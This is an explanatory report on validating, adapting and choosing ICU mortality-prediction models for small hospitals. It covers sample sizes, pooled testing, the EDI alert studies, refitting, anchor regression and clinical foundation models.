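
In the 2024 paper, Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 small validations of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30%. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A small ICU would need nearly three years to record 43 deaths, and its calibration plot could still make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated.

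A hospital with a fixed number of past records can calculate the margin they will give, as Riley and colleagues recommend. Grolleau and colleagues offer a free web tool for these calculations and suggest aiming for an AUROC interval no wider than 0.1. This hospital would need about 82 deaths, or five years' worth, to reach that width. The tool increases the number of patients step by step until the margin is small enough, but *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size when externally validating* (2026) shows that Newcombe's formula can also be solved directly.

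These margins cover only chance variation in the hospital's own patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues add a second source of uncertainty, which is that developing the model on a different sample of patients would have produced a different model. In their case study, this source accounted for 12% of the total variance for the Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) but 78% for the calibration slope. A hospital testing one fixed version can reasonably leave it out, because it will use that same version. It matters if the supplier refits the model, because a good result for the old version is then weaker evidence about the new one.

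Grolleau and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, the current reporting guideline for prediction model studies, requires researchers to justify the size of a validation study. PROBAST+AI is a companion tool for judging the quality and risk of bias of such studies. Justifying the sample size would also help in a hospital's internal check, even though it isn't a published study. Reporting "AUROC 0.80, range 0.69 to 0.91, 16 deaths" to a hospital board is more honest than reporting only "AUROC 0.80".

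### Should local tests replace external validation?

Youssef and colleagues want recurring local validation to replace external validation as the main way to judge a model. They argue that researchers often choose external datasets for their availability, and that each validation result applies only to one population at one time. Their main example is Epic's first sepsis model. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic has since announced that it will fit the new version to each site's patients.

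The sepsis model is a good reason to test locally. It is a weaker reason to reject external validation, because the later studies were external validations, which tested a finished model on new patients. Without those studies, other hospitals would have had only the company's figures.

In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care and one of Youssef's co-authors, argues that a model based purely on biology should work everywhere, but one that depends on how a hospital operates doesn't have to. If a model of readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai, Shah would suspect a mistake. Shah therefore suggests that hospitals share "recipes" for training and testing local models rather than expect one finished model to suit everyone.

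Shah counts mortality among the operational predictions, which seems too broad because a mortality model can rely mostly on physiology or mostly on data that reflect staff behaviour. In Pike's Boston-trained models, trends in physiology helped at other hospitals, but recording habits did not.

The recipe approach also assumes that a hospital has enough patients to follow it. Youssef and colleagues respond that even small amounts of local data can help adapt a model, and cite a deterioration model that researchers adapted to COVID-19 patients in the first weeks of the pandemic. But a hospital can't use the same patients to adjust a model and to test it fairly. If it uses this year's 16 deaths to adjust the model, it has to wait another year to begin the test. Frequent updating makes this worse, because the hospital has to start collecting test patients again after each update.

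The argument for testing a model at many hospitals is that a new hospital can use the results before it has its own. Collins and colleagues argue that a model that succeeds in diverse settings is more likely to work in similar places where nobody has tested it. Youssef and colleagues object that there is no validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. The study of ten eICU hospitals gives their objection some support, because the statistical distance between two hospitals' data was only weakly related to the loss of accuracy.

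A hospital with 16 deaths a year can learn more by combining its own test of a model with tests from other hospitals than by using either alone. Suppose a model has been tested at many similar hospitals, where its true AUROC averaged 0.81 with a standard deviation of 0.03 between hospitals. The small hospital then measures 0.70 on its own patients, with a standard error of 0.058. Weighting each figure by one divided by its variance gives the local result about a fifth of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.79, give or take 0.05. The low local score is a reason to check the data feed for a fault, but it is not strong evidence that the model ranks patients poorly.

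If the results used in that calculation all come from large teaching hospitals, the average and the spread may both be wrong for a six-bed ICU. Small hospitals need external validations done at other small hospitals, and these are rare.

### Testing as a group

Small hospitals could produce that evidence by combining their records, as Riley and colleagues suggest when one dataset is too small. Ten hospitals with 16 deaths each would have 160 deaths and 2,000 admissions in a year. The margin for a shared AUROC would be about ±0.036, slightly less than the average loss. Eleven hospitals would reach the 176 deaths needed for the calibration slope in one year, instead of the 11 years a single hospital would need.

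Hospitals that pool their data would have to run the same version of the model and count deaths the same way. They should calculate the AUROC within each hospital and then average the results. Merging the records would compare patients who died at one hospital with survivors at another, so differences between the hospitals' death rates could raise or lower the result. A large centre's patients could also dominate the merged result, as happened in Tennessee.

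A large centre that receives the group's transfers can still help by reporting which of those patients died. The small hospitals then no longer have to count transferred patients as survivors or leave them out.

The model can still do much worse at one hospital than the pooled result suggests, so each member would need its own silent run to catch a wrong unit or a missing laboratory feed. But the group could find out whether the model generally works in hospitals like theirs, which no single member can do alone.

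### Accurate predictions and fewer deaths

An accurate model can save lives only if staff do something useful with its predictions. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports a study in *NEJM AI* by Thomas Nahass and colleagues of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the New Jersey network's hospitals. The study compared deaths before and after the hospitals began sending EDI alerts to their rapid response teams, the critical-care staff who assess ward patients whose condition is worsening.

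*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes software that recalculates a patient's EDI score every 15 minutes from 31 items in the record. If the score is above 60, the software sends a message to the rapid response team's phones, unless the patient is already receiving ICU-level or comfort care, or has triggered a rapid response or a sepsis alert within the past six hours.

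After the change, a team was called in 37.5% of high-risk hospital stays, up from 25.3%, and deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower, which would lower a starting risk of 23.1% to about 19.8%, a relative reduction of 14%. Without the adjustment, the odds fell by about 24%, so part of the raw improvement came from differences between the earlier and later patients.

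The study was a before-and-after comparison, so Pennic's claim that it "proved" the effect is too strong. Other changes over the same period could have contributed, including the network's move to Epic, which was still under way while it tested the tool. Closer attention could also have changed which patients counted as high-risk. If nurses recorded more observations, more patients with mild illness might have crossed the threshold, which would have lowered the group's death rate even if no one was saved.

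Another study of the EDI used a stronger design on fewer patients. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* covers four general medicine units at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. It compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be nearly alike apart from the alert. The alerts were followed by fewer escalations of care, such as emergency calls and transfers to intensive care. Mortality did not fall, according to The Hospitalist's summary, but the four units probably had too few deaths near the threshold to rule out a modest reduction.

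Neither result depends on the EDI becoming more accurate. In New Jersey, the researchers credit the combination of staff training, greater awareness and the alerts. The senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". A small hospital can install the same score, but it may not have a critical-care team to respond to its alerts overnight. The 11 hospitals included community hospitals, but the network's announcement gives only a combined result for all 11.

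If the alerts saved lives, they also made the score look less accurate. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the change to 18.6% afterwards, so a routine check would count a larger share of the alarms as false. A hospital that recalibrated the model on the later patients would lower the predicted risks of the people its staff were saving. After a model goes live, falling death rates among flagged patients can mean that the model is getting worse or that the response is working, and the hospital needs its silent-period results to help distinguish these explanations.

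A small hospital can't measure the benefit on its own either. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 23.1% to 18.6%, it would need about 1,270 high-risk patients before the change and as many after it. With 100 such patients a year, that would take more than 25 years. It can more easily measure whether staff respond, by counting how many alerts lead to a bedside assessment and how quickly.

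## Should a small hospital borrow a model, retrain it or build its own?

A hospital with 200 ICU admissions and 16 deaths a year should usually borrow a model built on data from many hospitals and, if necessary, correct the overall level of risk it predicts. The options differ in how much of the model they estimate from local data, and estimating more of it requires more patients. Recalibration changes only the one or two numbers in the formula from the section on patient mix. Refitting starts from the borrowed model's weights and adjusts them to fit the local patients. Building a new model means estimating every weight from local patients alone.

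### How much local data each option needs

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, measured where each option works best, using nine ICU databases from the United States, Europe and China with 400,000 patients in total. For each database, they trained a model on other databases and tested it on local patients. They then drew random groups of 25 or more local patients and used each group both to refit the outside model and, separately, to train a new model on that group alone. They repeated this 20 times for each group size.

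The best choice depended on the number of local patients. The outside model did best unchanged when there were very few, the refitted model did best when there were more, and a model using only local data did best when there were very many.

The same experiment shows how many local patients a purely local model needs to match the outside model. For five of the six main databases, the number was about 1,500 to 15,000, depending on the database and on what the model predicted. The outside data stopped helping once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. A hospital with 200 admissions a year would need 7.5 to 75 years to collect 1,500 to 15,000 patients, and at least 50 years to collect enough that outside data no longer helped.

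Some ICUs gain much less from outside data. At a Chinese children's hospital, outside data improved predictions of lactate or creatinine only about as much as data from 100 local patients would, because the models were trained mainly on adults. Outside data also helped less for a database from Salzburg and for one from 12 hospitals around Chicago. The Chicago records contain fewer measurements than the others, which may be part of the reason. If so, small hospitals with sparse records can expect less from a borrowed model than these ranges suggest.

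The models in this study predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and future lactate and creatinine levels, but not death. The eICU data contained almost four usable creatinine results per patient, whereas a mortality model has only one outcome per patient to learn from. A purely local mortality model would therefore probably need more patients to match an outside model. That would make outside data more useful for predicting death, unless the warning signs of death differ more between hospitals than those of kidney injury do.

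### How refitting works

For a linear model, Londschien and colleagues choose the new weights β that make this total, taken over the local patients, as small as possible:

sum of (outcome − prediction)² + α × (distance between β and the outside weights)²

The sum of squared errors pulls the weights towards values that fit the local data, while the other term penalizes moving away from the borrowed weights, with α setting the strength of the penalty. For yes-or-no outcomes, a different measure of error replaces the sum of squares, but the principle is the same.

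Suppose a model has one input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The borrowed weight is 0.8, but the local patients alone would give 0.2. With α = 400 and 200 local patients, the refitted weight is (200 × 0.2 + 400 × 0.8) / 600 = 0.6, which is closer to the borrowed weight than to the local one. With 4,000 local patients, it is about 0.25.

For boosted trees, the researchers keep each tree's splits, such as whether lactate is above 2, and update only the values at the ends of the branches. Each new value is a blend of the old one and one estimated from local patients. If no local patient reaches the end of a branch, the old value stays. This suits small samples because updating a value takes fewer patients than finding a good threshold.

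Choosing α is difficult for a small hospital. The researchers chose it by cross-validation, which splits the local patients into five portions and tests on each in turn. With 16 deaths, each portion would contain about three, too few to distinguish a good α from a bad one. A supplier that has already refitted its model at similar hospitals could recommend a value instead.

With a neural network, the hospital also has to decide which layers to retrain. When Pardo and colleagues moved their Boston network to Amsterdam, retraining only the final layers gave an AUROC of 0.926. Retraining only the part that processes the hour-by-hour measurements gave 0.973, almost the same as retraining everything (0.974). All three figures are inflated because they come from the last 48 hours of each stay, but that affects them equally. The retraining used 6,609 Amsterdam stays, so these results don't show that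 a hospital could do the same with 200.

### Does the same pattern hold for deaths?

The study from Dresden and Boston, which did predict death, seems to favour local models at much smaller sample sizes. At about 500 patients, a logistic regression trained only on Dresden patients overtook one that also used Boston data. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that outside models or data are worthwhile only when a hospital has very few patients of its own or none.

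The experiment doesn't fully support that advice. With 500 Dresden patients, the combined model was trained on more than 100 Boston samples for each Dresden patient, so it was nearly a pure Boston model. Refitting would have given the Dresden patients more influence. At Dresden's death rate of 5.7%, 500 patients include about 28 deaths, or one for each of the model's 28 inputs. A model fitted to so few deaths is unlikely to be good, so the Dresden-only model probably did better than the combined model because the Boston data suited Dresden so badly.

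The paper gives some of the reasons for the poor fit. The average recorded share of oxygen in the air that patients breathed was 55% in Boston but 31% in Dresden, probably because Dresden's records include patients breathing ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen. Models trained at the two hospitals learned opposite effects for this input and for albumin, a blood protein, although albumin values were similarly distributed in both places. A small hospital could catch the oxygen problem by comparing averages, but it would need records of many deaths to catch the albumin problem.

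Two other results suggest that outside data stay useful for longer. In the American study by Johnson and colleagues, a borrowed model still ranked patients better than a local one trained on 2,400 of the hospital's own patients. Mutnuri, Stelfox and colleagues (2024) tested refitting directly in *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction*. They trained a neural network on data from 15 ICUs in Alberta and refitted it to Boston patients from MIMIC-III, using random portions of the Boston training set, from 1% upwards, to imitate a shortage of data.

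They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and equals 0.5 for guessing. These are the results for death within 30 days using 1% of the data, which was between 200 and 250 patients:

| Model | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Alberta network, refitted to Boston patients | 0.674 (0.576–0.708) |
| New network, Boston patients only | 0.664 (0.615–0.697) |
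| New logistic regression, Boston patients only | 0.582 (0.551–0.613) |

The table only weakly supports Mutnuri and colleagues' suggestion that ICUs with as few as 200 patients could benefit from their network. With 200 patients, the refitted network beat the new one by 0.01, and its results varied more. For kidney injury, it did worse than both alternatives.

Logistic regression was also probably better than it looks in the table. It often had a higher AUROC than the refitted network, which the researchers interpret as a bias towards predicting survival. But AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a model with a good AUROC and poor balanced accuracy usually needs only a different threshold, which the hospital can set at no cost.

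The study did not test calibration, which was probably poor because the researchers rebalanced the training data to make deaths as common as survivals. Only 12.4% of the Boston patients died, and correcting for that difference alone would lower a predicted risk of 50% to about 12%.

The results with more data are more convincing. The refitted network had the best balanced accuracy with up to half of the training set (about 12,600 patients), but the new network overtook it at three-quarters (about 18,900). This crossover falls within the range of 10,000 to 50,000 patients that Londschien and colleagues found for other outcomes.

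A random 1% of a Boston teaching hospital's patients still differ a lot from a small hospital's patients. They had the same equipment and doctors as the other 99%, and the study excluded anyone whose record lacked more than a fifth of the inputs. They also died more often than the small hospital's patients, so 250 of them would include about 31 deaths, nearly twice as many as the small hospital records in a year.

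### A certified model in Leiden

Certified models still need local work. Pacmed Critical, a commercial tool certified for use in the European Union, estimates the risk that a patient who leaves the ICU will be readmitted or die within seven days. It uses boosted trees and was built at a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78.

de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested it at Leiden University Medical Center, another Dutch university hospital whose patients were similar in age, sex and weight. The Leiden data covered 10,052 admissions between 2011 and 2019. In 577 of them (5.7%), the patient was readmitted or died. Only 103 patients died, so this is mostly evidence about readmission.

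| Version | AUROC on 2018–2019 patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| As delivered from Amsterdam | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |
| Retrained on Leiden data, 2011–2015 | 0.79 (0.76–0.82) |
| Retrained on Leiden data, 2011–2017 | 0.79 (0.76–0.83) |

Retraining recovered all of the lost accuracy, and the two extra years of data brought no further improvement. However, the paper's "retraining" was close to building a new model, because the team reused Amsterdam's methods but fitted the model to Leiden patients. They also added inputs that the original lacked, including the ICU specialty and more measures of severity, which may explain some of the improvement.

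The retrained versions still needed recalibrating because their predictions were too extreme and too low overall. de Hond and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each predicted risk with the event rate among patients with similar predictions. Afterwards, every version had a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Isotonic regression always produces those values, apart from rounding, when researchers test it on the same patients they used to fit it. If they did that here, the values are weak evidence of how well calibrated the models would be for future patients.

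The technical work was considerable even between two hospitals about 40 kilometres apart. Amsterdam used Epic's record system and Leiden used HiX, so the team had to match the inputs one by one and drop those with unreliable data. If Leiden's admissions were spread evenly over the nine years, the 2011–2015 data covered about 5,600 admissions, which the small hospital would need 28 years to collect.

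### Is it enough to train on many hospitals?

If a small hospital can't do much retraining, the borrowed model has to work well from the start. The obvious way to ensure this is to train the model on data from several hospitals, so that it is less likely to learn patterns specific to one hospital.

Rockenschaub and colleagues trained neural networks on data pooled from three of their four databases and tested them on the fourth. The pooled networks usually did about as well as the best network trained on a single database. This is useful because a hospital borrowing a single-source model can't reliably tell beforehand which source would suit it, and pooling largely removes the need to guess. The researchers expect pooled models to improve as more hospitals contribute data, because a hospital adopting one will be more likely to resemble a contributor. For a six-bed ICU, that depends on whether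 any small hospitals contribute.

Pooling helped calibration less, since the pooled networks often overestimated risk. This may be because 15.8% of the Amsterdam patients died, compared with 5.5% to 8.2% elsewhere. A network that gave each database equal weight would overestimate risk at most other hospitals.

The researchers also tested five training methods designed to help models transfer, and none was consistently better than ordinary pooling. The most dependable, GroupDRO, concentrates on the database where the network performs worst. For predicting death, it changed the AUROC by −0.001 to +0.015. Another method, Fishr, lowered the AUROC on all four databases, in one case by 0.143.

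### Penalizing errors that differ between hospitals

Anchor regression, the method Londschien and colleagues tested, worked better. It is based on the idea that causal effects vary less between hospitals than clinical practice does. Drugs that raise blood pressure do so in every hospital, but the link between those drugs and death varies with local practice. A model that relies on such a link will overestimate risk at some hospitals and underestimate it at others. Anchor regression penalizes this pattern of errors during training.

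For each training hospital with n patients, the method adds up:

sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × n × (average error)²

The method then chooses the weights that minimize the total across all hospitals. Errors that cancel out within a hospital don't affect the added penalty, but predicting too high or too low on average there does. When γ is 1, the penalty disappears and the method is ordinary regression.

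An invented example compares two models at two hospitals with 100 patients each.

| | Average squared error | Average error at each hospital | Total when γ = 1 | Total when γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1.00 | +0.3 and −0.3 | 200 | 254 |
| Model Q | 1.05 | +0.1 and −0.1 | 210 | 216 |

Ordinary regression selects model P, which is slightly more accurate overall. With γ set to 4, the method instead selects model Q, whose errors differ less between the two hospitals. Model Q is the safer choice for a third hospital that differs from these two in the same way they differ from each other, but to a greater degree.

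In Londschien and colleagues' boosted-tree version, the squared error for creatinine fell by about 1% at four of the databases and about 3% at the children's hospital. Small gains like these can be equivalent to a lot of data, because accuracy improves slowly as a model gets more patients. On some databases, a model trained only on local data needed about twice as many patients to match the outside model after this change.

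The method did not help everywhere, and γ is difficult to choose. The researchers left out one training database at a time and found the γ that worked best on the omitted database. This typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the most unusual hospitals. So the method helps most at hospitals unlike those in the training data, where developers have the least information for choosing γ. Developers also need data from several hospitals to apply the method, so a small hospital can only ask whether its supplier has used it or something similar.

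### Foundation models

Developers first train a foundation model on a very large number of patient records, without using data on who died. They might hide some measurements and train the model to fill them in, or train it to forecast the next few hours. They then adapt it to a particular prediction (fine-tuning). This could suit small hospitals because the first stage uses records from every patient, including survivors, and only fine-tuning requires recorded deaths.

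ICareFM is the largest of these models for intensive care. Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2026) trained it on 650,000 ICU stays, with more than a billion measurements, from the United States, several European countries and China. In *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*, they report that it did better than conventional machine learning and other recent foundation models, and that it also worked at hospitals outside its training data.

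Londschien and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ICareFM, report that the model, used unchanged at a new hospital, performs about as well as one trained on several thousand local patients. They also report that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. By this rule, if 650,000 outside stays are equivalent to 4,000 local patients, 2.6 million stays would be equivalent to 8,000. Larger collections should therefore keep improving borrowed models, but more and more slowly.

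A small hospital may not be able to get ICareFM yet. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (Jagd, DeVries and Winther, 2025) noted that neither the model nor its code was open. Burger and colleagues have since said they are preparing an easily downloadable version of the dataset.

Jagd and colleagues released an open alternative. They trained a network on two databases to forecast measurements, then fine-tuned it on a third to predict death. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network from scratch on the third database alone. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which the Duke study also reported.

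| Third database | 1,000 local stays, fine-tuned / new | 5,000 local stays, fine-tuned / new | 9,000 local stays, fine-tuned / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 0.284 / 0.209 | 0.339 / 0.301 | 0.352 / 0.316 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.362 / 0.276 | 0.419 / 0.363 | 0.436 / 0.371 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.290 / 0.261 | 0.381 / 0.350 | 0.388 / 0.384 |

The eICU row is the best evidence. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital and overlap in time, so some patients may appear in both. Londschien and colleagues removed part of MIMIC-III for this reason. In the eICU test, the foundation model had been trained only on Boston data, yet with 1,000 local stays it performed much better than a new network.

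In the MIMIC-III test, the foundation model was consistently better only above about 500 local stays, which the small hospital would need two and a half years to collect. The comparison included only neural networks, which tend to do badly with so little data, so a simpler local model might have come closer to the foundation model's performance.

Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025) show in *PULSE-ICU* how much a foundation model can depend on fine-tuning. They trained the model on 951 kinds of event from 57,726 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV and adapted it to 18 prediction tasks, including mortality. Without any local data, its average AUROC on outside databases was only about 0.65. Simple logistic regressions did far better when Singh and colleagues moved them between American hospitals, though the two studies used different tests.

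Fine-tuning with 1% of the Bern data, or roughly 300 stays, raised the AUROC there to between 0.812 and 0.861. This is the most encouraging result for a hospital with a few hundred patients. But Bern's monitors recorded an average of 3,471 events per stay, compared with 215 in eICU, so a small hospital's 300 stays would contain much less information. A model fine-tuned on 30% of the local data beat a new network trained on all of it, except on eICU.

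The advantage over simpler methods is less clear. On eICU, Jang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.864 for death in the ICU after local fine-tuning, compared with 0.848 for a logistic regression. For death in hospital on MIMIC-IV, boosted trees reached 0.886 and PULSE-ICU 0.880. These differences mean little because the figures for logistic regression and boosted trees come from earlier papers with somewhat different patients. A small hospital needs a comparison with a recalibrated logistic regression borrowed from many hospitals, but neither PULSE-ICU nor the model from Jagd and colleagues has been tested against one.

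*A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* examines a model that Stanford Medicine trained on coded records, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, from 2.57 million patients. The researchers tested it at a children's hospital in Toronto and on MIMIC-IV, a dataset from a Boston hospital, with death in hospital among the outcomes. At each hospital, the Stanford model ranked patients by risk better, on average, than a model from the other hospital did. This may be because the Stanford model was trained on more data, or because the Toronto patients were children and the Boston patients were adults.

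The study also tested continued pretraining, in which a hospital trains the shared model further on its own records before fine-tuning it. This step doesn't require recorded deaths either. But a model that depends on coded records could have the same trouble with new patients as other models that rely on medical history.

Simpler methods can compete with a foundation model trained on health records. In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, a US-trained model explained 70.5% of the variation in length of stay at an Italian hospital. A model based on simple counts of medical codes explained 68.5% and did better in some departments, such as oncology.

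Small hospitals could also help train future foundation models without handing over their records. In federated training, each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the weights. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* reports that three American health systems did this with 122,251 intensive-care hospitalizations and kept most of the performance of training on pooled records. All three are large academic systems, so the model has not been trained on small hospitals' records.

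General-purpose language models could in principle estimate a patient's risk from the notes and results in the chart, without local training. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are sceptical of such models in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. However, their paper covers hospital operations in general, not deaths in small ICUs, and more capable models have appeared since it came out in March 2026. A hospital that wants to try one should first test it without showing clinicians its predictions, as it would any other model.

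### What each option demands of a small hospital

The table applies these options to the hospital with 16 deaths a year. The time for building a new model follows the common rule of thumb of at least ten deaths per input.

| Option | What the local deaths have to determine | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a borrowed model unchanged | Nothing, except whether it has failed badly | About a year of testing |
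| Correct the overall level of risk | One number | One to three years |
| Correct the level and the spread | Two numbers | About six years |
| Refit or fine-tune the model | How far to move dozens of weights, or many more | Uncertain, probably several years |
| Build a new model with 17 inputs | At least 17 weights | About 11 years |

A hospital that uses a model unchanged still has to connect it to the record system and match its inputs to the local records. Retraining a model requires both steps too. A hospital that builds its own model also has to connect it, but has no outside definitions to match.

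A hospital can correct a borrowed model's overall level of risk too early. After one year and 16 deaths, the standard error of the logarithm of the standardized mortality ratio (SMR) is √(0.92/16) = 0.24, or an error of about 27%. If the model's predictions are wrong by less than that, a full correction will on average make them worse. After three years and 48 deaths, this threshold falls to about 15%.

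A partial correction avoids much of this problem and works like the penalty in refitting. Suppose that at similar hospitals, the logarithm of the model's true SMR averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The hospital should then apply 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.24²), or about 61%, of the correction its own data suggest. If it measures an SMR of 1.5, it would multiply the odds of death by about 1.28 rather than 1.5. As more deaths accumulate, it can apply more of the correction. The supplier would have to provide the 0.3 figure from its other customers.

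Refitting and fine-tuning require someone who can retrain a model and check that the new version is better. Computing power is not necessarily an obstacle, since Londschien and colleagues trained 1,000 boosted trees on a million observations in about a minute on a 32-core machine. Small hospitals are short of skilled staff and of recorded deaths for a model to learn from. Adding synthetic patients does not reliably make up for the missing deaths, because it improved calibration at some of the eICU hospitals and worsened it at others.

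A group of small hospitals can do much more than one alone. With 160 deaths a year between them, ten hospitals of this size could refit a borrowed model on one year's patients and test it on the next year's. Each hospital could then partly correct the overall level of risk for its own patients. They could also share one analyst. They would still need the outside data, because even at 2,000 admissions a year, they would take at least five years to reach the number of patients at which Londschien and colleagues found that such data stopped helping.
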